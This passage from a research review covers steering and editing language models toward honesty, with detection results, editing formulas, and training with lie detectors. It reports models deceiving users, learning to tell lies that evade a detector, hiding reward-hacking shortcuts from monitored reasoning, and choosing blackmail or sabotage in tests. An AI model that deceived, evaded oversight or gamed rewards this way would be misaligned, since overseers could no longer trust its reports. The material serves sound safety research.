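|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous omission | 49.7 | 17.4 | 26.3 | 14.0 | 55.2 |
| Instructed omission | 79.9 | 14.3 | 58.0 | 40.2 | 95.2 |
| Instructed fabrication | 91.0 | 6.9 | 19.1 | 37.8 | 60.0 |

Directions taken from the prompt worked better in every comparison. The reverse was true for detection, where probes could detect spontaneous deception from the reply but hardly at all from the end of the prompt.

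A vector can steer well even if it comes from a place where a probe finds almost no signal, because the signal can be weak in each example and still point the right way on average. By the bell-curve formula for pooled neurons, the prompt probe's AUROC of 0.604 corresponds to a gap of about 0.37 standard deviations, too small to classify single replies reliably. Luikham rescaled each direction to a standard length before using it, so a small original gap did not make the push small.

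Directions derived from instructed lies steered better in most cases than those derived from spontaneous lies, although probes trained on spontaneous lies transferred better. An engineer who chose a steering vector by how accurately it detected lies would often have chosen one that steered less well.

### One direction that does both

*Caught and Corrected*, by Jared Glover, founder of CapSen AI, reports the opposite result. It describes 48 scenarios in which a model discovers an awkward fact and then has to answer a question about it. For example, a sales assistant learns that a battery is defective, or an AI agent finds that its error rate is high enough to get it shut down. Nothing in the prompt tells the model to lie. Another model graded about 6,900 replies, and the direction is the difference between the average activations for deceptive and honest replies.

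The signal detected dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.84 on Gemma-3-4B and between 0.92 and 0.97 on three larger models. To test correction, Glover explicitly told the models to hide the problem, which reduced the share of honest replies to between 0% and 7%. Steering raised that share to 77%, 89% and 99% in Gemma models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and to 88% in Llama-3.3-70B. When Glover added an instruction to answer honestly, only 1% to 11% of replies were honest.

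These are some of the strongest steering results for deception, but the claim that one direction both detects and corrects dishonesty needs qualifying. Glover tried four vectors, including one for concealment and one for false statements. The false-statement vector worked best on the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models, so the highest figures for those two seem to come from a different vector than the main detector. All four vectors still raised honesty far above its starting level in every model.

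Glover also found a gap between detecting deception and correcting it, though across layers rather than tokens. Depending on the model, the direction detected deception in 17 to 60 layers but corrected it in only 3 to 9. This would make sense if a few middle layers determine whether the model will reveal the fact. A vector added later would be too late to change the outcome, even though later layers still carry a trace of it.

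Herbster and colleagues found that steering models along a single honesty direction made them more honest in several settings. They derived the direction from 50 scenarios in which a model had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw, and had to either report it truthfully or cover it up. Steering raised Llama-3.3-70B's honesty on the MASK benchmark from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%. It also helped an AI investigator uncover habits that other researchers had trained models to conceal, raising the share it found from 42–44% to 83–91%.

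The direction came from the original model but still worked on these retrained versions. *AuditBench* (2026), the benchmark that supplied the models, derived its honesty vectors from each retrained model separately, but the investigator found only 35% to 39% of the habits with them. *AuditBench* added its vectors at layer 40, while Herbster and colleagues tested every layer and chose one near layer 26. The choice of layer may explain only part of the gap, since the training examples and the steering method also differed.

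### Why the results disagree

All the directions in this table came from activations that separate one kind of answer or question from another.

| Study | Model | What the direction separates | What the study measured | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyoma | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Lies in a fiction game and direct answers | True answers recovered | 0 of 8 |
| Galeone and colleagues | Gemma 2-2B | Invented and real names | Refusals to answer about invented names | Fewer refusals |
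| Ying and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Truth and falsehood of several kinds | Odds of the right answer to factual questions | About 7% lower |
| Luikham | Llama-3.1-70B | Spontaneous omissions and honest replies | Omission score | 49.7 to 55.2 |
| Glover | Four models, 4B to 70B | Spontaneous deception and honest replies | Honest replies despite an order to conceal | At most 7% before, 77% to 99% after |
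| Herbster and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | Honest and dishonest reports of a mistake | Honesty on MASK | 53.6% to 81.2% |

Model size may be part of the explanation, since the failures in the first three rows come from smaller models and Glover's results improved with size in the Gemma family. But Glover succeeded with a 4-billion-parameter model, while Galeone and colleagues found that Gemma 2-9B was harder to steer than the 2-billion-parameter version.

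The prompts used to find the direction may explain part of the failure. Nyoma's main direction came from lies told in a fiction game, so it may have represented fiction as much as lying. That would explain why adding it made the model write as if it were telling a story. But a direction taken from lies in a bluffing game worked no better, so the fiction prompts can't fully explain the failure.

The studies also used steering for different tasks. In Glover's scenarios the awkward fact was already in the conversation, so an honest model only had to repeat it. Galeone and colleagues needed the model to turn a sense of unfamiliarity into a refusal, and Ying and colleagues needed it to recall facts better. Steering can't make a model reveal information it doesn't have. Still, honesty improved on MASK, where many questions require the model to recall facts.

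The hardest conflict to explain is between Glover and Luikham. Both took a direction from replies containing spontaneous deception, and both used 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. The strength of the push along that direction explains some of the disagreement. When Luikham halved it, the omission score fell from 49.7 to 37.4 and the replies remained coherent. At full strength, coherence fell to 82 out of 100. At one and a half times full strength, it fell to 56 and the omission score rose to 75.4. A garbled reply leaves out the relevant fact, so it can count as an omission even if the model is no longer being deceptive.

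Steering strength doesn't fully explain the difference between the two results. Luikham's weaker steering had almost no effect on omissions the model made under instruction (79.7, against 79.9 without steering), whereas Glover's direction overcame an instruction to conceal. Luikham also changed 14 layers at once, and the two studies used different scenarios and graders. Testing each study's vectors on the other's scenarios would show which of these differences matters.

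### What else changes

A steering vector affects every reply while it is switched on, including replies that were already honest. Herbster and colleagues therefore compared three ways of applying their direction. The simplest adds the same vector at every token. The other two first measure the token's position ρ along the direction, and change it only if ρ is below a boundary m that separates dishonest activations from honest ones. One moves the token to a fixed target s, so that

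change = s − ρ

and the other moves it across the boundary in proportion to its distance from it:

change = 2α(m − ρ)

Suppose m is 0, s is 2 and α is 1. A clearly dishonest token at −3 moves by 5 under the first rule and 6 under the second. A token at −0.1, barely on the dishonest side, moves by 2.1 under the first rule but only 0.2 under the second.

This difference had a large effect on Llama-3.3-70B. The last column below, taken from the team's post *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, shows how often a judge preferred the steered model's answers to ordinary requests over the unsteered model's. A value of 50% would mean that steering did no harm.

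| Method | Honesty on MASK | Preferred on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.6% | 50% |
| Same vector at every token | 77.1% | 9% |
| Move to a fixed target | 81.2% | 9% |
| Move in proportion to distance | 75.5% | 42% |

The method with the highest honesty score did as much damage to ordinary answers as the simplest one. Many tokens in ordinary requests fell near or below the boundary, and the method moved every token below it to the target. Moving tokens in proportion to their distance from the boundary kept most of the gain in honesty and did much less damage.

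The team also tested steering in the game *Among Us*, in which impostors have to lie to the rest of the crew to win. Steering the impostors towards honesty raised the crew's share of wins from 49% to 95% with the fixed target and to 80% with the proportional method. With the fixed target, the impostors may have lost partly because they had become worse at ordinary tasks, so the 80% figure is better evidence that steering made them more honest.

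"Honesty" vectors can also change a model's tone. In one of Glover's examples, the battery loses about 40% of its capacity in six months. The steered sales assistant admits the defect but adds that the battery "degrades completely" and is "unfixable". The grader scored this reply as fully honest, although the first claim exaggerates and the stated facts don't support the second. The vector may make the model more willing to confess or give bad news, whether or not the details are right. Herbster and colleagues' direction could have the same problem, since it came from models admitting or hiding mistakes. A good check would be to steer a model that has nothing to confess and count the faults it invents.

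*AntiPaSTO* (2026) includes a similar check, in which the model chooses blue or red as its favourite colour. Steering for honesty shouldn't change the answer, and if it does, the intervention is too broad. Random vectors are another useful control. In Luikham's experiment, subtracting the instructed direction turned 97% of spontaneous fabrications into honest replies, but subtracting a random direction did so 35% of the time. Some of those replies would probably have been honest on a second attempt anyway.

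More basically, steering might change only a model's words and not its disposition. *The Road To Honest AI* raises this doubt about a vector for power-seeking, which might make a model want power or only make it mention power. The two are harder to separate for honesty, because a model lies with words. But an honest disposition should hold across many kinds of lie. Herbster and colleagues leave sycophancy to future work, and their vector might reduce only some kinds of lie, just as the brain stimulation reduced cheating only when people cheated for their own benefit.

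### What to change

The correction based on the single-neuron view, raising or lowering the activity of a few neurons, has the weakest support. Scaling H-Neurons changed how readily models complied with users but did not reliably change how honest they were. Galeone and colleagues switched off the 500 neurons in one layer that best distinguished invented names from real ones, and the model's behaviour stayed the same. Amplifying an autoencoder feature that was active for unfamiliar names, by up to 50 times, did not increase refusals either.

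Some autoencoder features strongly affect a model's behavior. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) reports that raising a feature for secrecy to five times its usual maximum made Claude 3 Sonnet plan, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user. But such a feature is a direction across many of the model's units, so the result is better evidence for steering along directions than for changing single neurons.

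Adding a direction is the best-supported method at present, particularly when the model already represents the truth but doesn't report it. The results of Luikham, Glover, and Herbster and colleagues all support this use in large models. These results don't show that honesty consists of one direction, because the added vector passes through many later components, any of which may produce the honest reply.

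On the circuit view, it makes sense to intervene at several points. Inference-time intervention did this by changing selected attention heads, and switching off 12 heads stopped most instructed lies in Llama-3.1-8B. Glover's vector worked only in a narrow range of layers, which also fits this view. Nobody has yet compared changes to a known lying circuit with a well-chosen vector on the same lies, with both doing equal damage to ordinary answers, so it is unclear whether intervening at several points is worth the extra effort.

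An engineer can use different directions to detect dishonesty and to correct it. A probe on the reply could trigger the intervention, which would add a vector taken from the prompt in earlier layers. Intervening only when the probe detects a lie would do less damage to ordinary answers, but the model might already have written part of the lie by then.

Steering also has to continue for as long as the model is in use, unless engineers use it to produce training examples. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes AI agents that looked for ways to make a model less sycophantic. Nearly all their proposals involved using activation steering, instead of the usual prompting, to get non-sycophantic answers from the model and then training it on those answers.

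## Whether finding where honesty sits tells us how to edit it

Editing a model's weights has a lasting effect, unlike steering. Most editing research concerns facts because, according to *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026), a fact has a clear subject, relation and object, and researchers already have standard ways to score the result. Researchers don't yet know whether findings about facts hold for other things a model learns.

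Editing honesty is a different task from editing a fact, because honesty is a disposition. To edit a fact, a researcher might make a model answer "Sydney" instead of "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital, without changing its answers about other capitals. To make the model more honest, an engineer has to change what it asserts when something pushes it towards a falsehood, without changing any of the facts it stores. The change should also work for subjects the engineer never tested.

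### How researchers edit a fact

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), an early study, Damai Dai and colleagues looked for single neurons. They used integrated gradients, a method later used to search for truth neurons, to score how much each MLP neuron contributed to the correct answer, and kept the neurons that scored above a threshold.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the layers that matter most when a model recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs:

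1. The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", while the researchers record its activations.
2. They add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer.
3. They repeat the noisy run but restore one of the original activations, and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer 15 activation on the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from MLPs, so Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts when the model processes the end of a name.

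They then developed rank-one model editing (ROME), which treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory. The neurons' activations are a key, k, and the MLP's output, Wk, is the value stored under that key. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME works as follows:

1. It computes the key by averaging the neurons' activations at the end of "Space Needle" over many short texts.
2. It searches for a value, v, that makes the model answer "Paris" but changes its other predictions about the Space Needle as little as possible.
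3. It changes the weights so that the key k now retrieves v.

Without a correction that protects other memories, the third step is

new W = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k·k)

Suppose W returns every key unchanged, k is (1, 0) and v is (0, 2). After the edit, the key (1, 0) retrieves (0, 2), while (0, 1) still retrieves (0, 1). But the key (0.6, 0.8), which partly overlaps with k, now retrieves (0, 2) as well. An edit therefore also affects inputs that resemble its subject.

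On a test of 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the intended answer 22.2% of the time before editing and 99.8% after editing with ROME. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so success at inserting a fact is weak evidence that a method has found where the model stores it.

### The best layer to edit

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether causal tracing shows where to edit. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, completed correctly. They traced each fact, then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers in turn. If P is the probability of the false answer, their measure of success was

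rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

An edit that raises P from 0.2 to 0.9, for example, scores 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875.

If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work best at layers where the tracing effect is large. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The table shows how much of the variation in edit success each measure explained.

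| Used to predict success | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

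"Does Localization Inform Editing?" suggests that an edit at one layer can override what other layers have written to the residual stream, even if the model normally retrieves the fact elsewhere. The paper notes that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Causal tracing finds where a fact is available during an ordinary run, while an editor needs to know where changing the weights would change the answer.

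*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that rewording a prompt can change the result of causal tracing. Tracing located the fact of where the Eiffel Tower is at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording. These are only a few examples, but they suggest that some of the mismatch between where tracing locates a fact and where editing works best comes from tracing itself.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines models that fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right. The layers with the largest tracing effects were also the best to edit in one model, LLaDA (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation was only 0.33 in another, Dream. Tracing can be a good guide for some models, but the researchers had to try the edits to find out which.

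Locating neurons instead of layers may help more. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that a method selecting neurons for each fact beat earlier methods that locate a fact before editing it. The new method's edits succeeded more often and did less damage to unrelated facts, but the model's text became somewhat less fluent. The methods also differed in other ways, so better localization may not explain the whole gain.

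### What an edit for honesty would change

ROME needs a key and a value, and there is no obvious choice of either for honesty. The key would have to be some pattern of activity that occurs whenever the model is about to lie. The value can't be an answer such as "Paris", because the true answer differs from question to question. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies ROME to moral judgements, which are closer to a disposition, but it takes each key from the words for a particular action, so each edit still targets one association.

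If the single-neuron view is right, an engineer could edit honesty by shrinking or enlarging the output weights of a few neurons. This would make permanent the kind of change that suppressed recall about Obama in Qwen2.5-7B. The edit should affect every kind of lie and leave knowledge intact, but it requires an honesty neuron, which nobody has found.

On the direction view, an engineer could stop the model from writing along a direction that promotes lying. If v is that direction, with length 1, the change to every matrix that writes to the residual stream is

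new W = W − v(vᵀW)

If v is (1, 0), this sets the first row of each matrix to zero, so no component can write to the first entry. But the edit may also remove information needed for an honest answer, if the same direction carries it. The engineer could instead strengthen an honesty direction by adding a fixed vector to a layer's output. This would steer the model permanently, and could damage ordinary answers in the same way as adding a vector at every token.

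If the circuit view is right, a lasting repair has to change several components or retrain much of the network. For instance, zeroing the output weights of the 12 heads behind instructed lies in Llama-3.1-8B should leave some dishonesty if other heads can do the same job or other lies use different heads.

### Successful edits in arbitrary places

Judging these views by which edit works can mislead, as an experiment on truthfulness shows. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) began with inference-time intervention, which steers the attention heads with the most accurate truth probes. They tested it on Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads, using questions from TruthfulQA. Steering the 16 heads with the best probes worked much better than steering 16 random heads, which seemed to show that truthfulness was located in the selected heads.

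They then replaced the steering vectors with trained changes to the weights. In each layer, the change adds

(a·o)b

to the residual stream, where o is the combined output of the layer's heads, and training chooses a and b to make true answers more likely than false ones. The first part works like a probe and the second like a steering vector. If a·o is 2 for one question and 0 for another, the edit adds 2b in the first case and nothing in the second. To localize an edit, Wang and Veitch allowed b to act only through the chosen heads.

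With these trained edits, editing 16 random heads often worked as well as editing the 16 selected ones. Both did about as well as an edit that could use every head. Wang and Veitch also tried editing 24 heads one at a time and found five that each worked just as well alone, though none of the five had an accurate probe.

An engineer may not need to edit a component that the behaviour already depends on, because training can give a component new influence over the answer even if it had little to do with truthfulness before. A successful edit to one head, neuron or direction is therefore poor evidence that truthfulness was located there.

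The experiment is less informative about honesty, because a model can score higher on TruthfulQA by making fewer mistakes without lying any less. The test questions also came from the same collection as the training questions. Editing attention heads that already carry a truth signal might still transfer better to unfamiliar lies, or do less damage to the model's other abilities.

### Training with a lie detector

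Another approach is to use a detector that reads an internal signal to decide which answers to reward, and let training determine which weights to change. The risk is that the model learns to evade the detector. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studied when this happens, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B.

They built a collection of about 65,000 examples, each with some background facts, a question, a truthful reply and a deceptive one. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. They trained a probe on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. The labels imitated reviewers who like a convincing lie but reject one that the detector flags:

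| Reply | Reward |
|---|---|
| Lie the detector misses | 2 |
| Truthful reply | 1 |
| Lie the detector catches | −1 |

The best strategy under these rewards is to tell only lies that the detector misses. A model that lied without regard to the detector would usually do badly. If the detector catches a share t of lies, the average reward for lying is

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

which is higher than the reward for honesty only if t is below one third.

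Cundy and Gleave compared two training methods. In GRPO, the model writes several replies to each question, and training reinforces those that score best. In DPO, the model learns from fixed pairs of replies that it did not write. The table shows three of the resulting models.

| Method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Deceptive replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
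| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception rose sharply to more than 85% once the detector caught fewer than about three quarters of lies. That threshold is well above one third, so the models had found lies that the detector missed, rather than just learning that lying was rewarded. Models trained with DPO had little chance to discover such lies, and their deception rate stayed below 25% for realistic detectors.

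The third condition was how far training allowed the model to move from an earlier, honest version of itself. GRPO maximised

reward − β × (difference from the earlier version)

where a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, raising β brought deception down towards zero. When β was below 0.05, about 90% of replies were undetected lies. At the lowest values these became formulaic, with openings such as "Initial reports suggest". With a detector that caught about 90%, β mattered much less.

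These thresholds may differ for other data, but they are high compared with what existing probes achieve. Goldowsky-Dill's probe caught 73.2% of lies after correction, close to the level at which GRPO began to produce evasion. Many of the evasive replies still scored higher than truthful ones, so a stricter threshold could have caught them, but with more false alarms.

The experiment also doesn't show whether a model would learn to hide or move its own honesty signal if training penalised that signal directly, which is the question most relevant to localization. Cundy and Gleave always ran the detector on the original model's activations, not on those of the model in training, so the trained models could evade it only through what they wrote.

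### A penalty on admissions

Training can also teach a model to stop admitting to a behavior without teaching it to stop the behavior. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts are ways to score well on a task without doing it as intended.

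Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs are a good measure of how many shortcuts the model took, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126, and the unmentioned ones increased from about 11 to 46.

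This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model. But in a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the process that set the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is probably why the model stopped mentioning them. Anyone judging the training by the model's admissions would have concluded that its conduct had improved, when it had probably worsened. Google cites the case as one reason it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

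### How widely training changes behaviour

An edit to a disposition succeeds only if it carries over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured this for several kinds of training at Anthropic. Their main tests gave a model a goal and a tempting but unethical way to reach it, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time.

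| Further training | Rate of unethical actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples with better explanations of the choice | About 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The advice data was the least similar to the tests, since the user faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it. But training on it matched the best result with 1/28 of the text, and the resulting model also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour. Training on situations like the tests improved test scores but did not reduce misconduct in separate audits.

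The quality of the explanations mattered. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, the rate was 19% instead of about 1%. In other experiments, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs together reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

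None of these tests isolates honesty, so they show that broad changes in conduct are possible but not that the models became less willing to lie. A study by Kutasov and colleagues bears directly on the difference between knowledge and honesty. They taught models new information about Claude either through documents or through chats in which the assistant stated it. The models that learned from documents recalled the information better and did better on a hallucination test. The researchers suggest that chats can teach a model that the assistant makes things up on the subject, rather than that the information is true. The same sentence in the training data could therefore change what a model represents as true or how freely it invents answers, depending on the format.

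A model's earlier learning also affects how far training carries over. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment training can adopt different values if they first learn from different documents about how they should behave. In Kutasov and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of its good conduct was tied to the Claude character.

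In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) is less optimistic, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This fits the weak results from training on situations like the tests. Kutasov and colleagues' more successful methods may be exceptions.

The number of weights an edit changes does not determine how widely it affects behaviour. Fine-tuning can change weights throughout a network and still improve behaviour only in familiar situations. Wang and Veitch, by contrast, improved a model's answers to new questions by changing how it used a single attention head.
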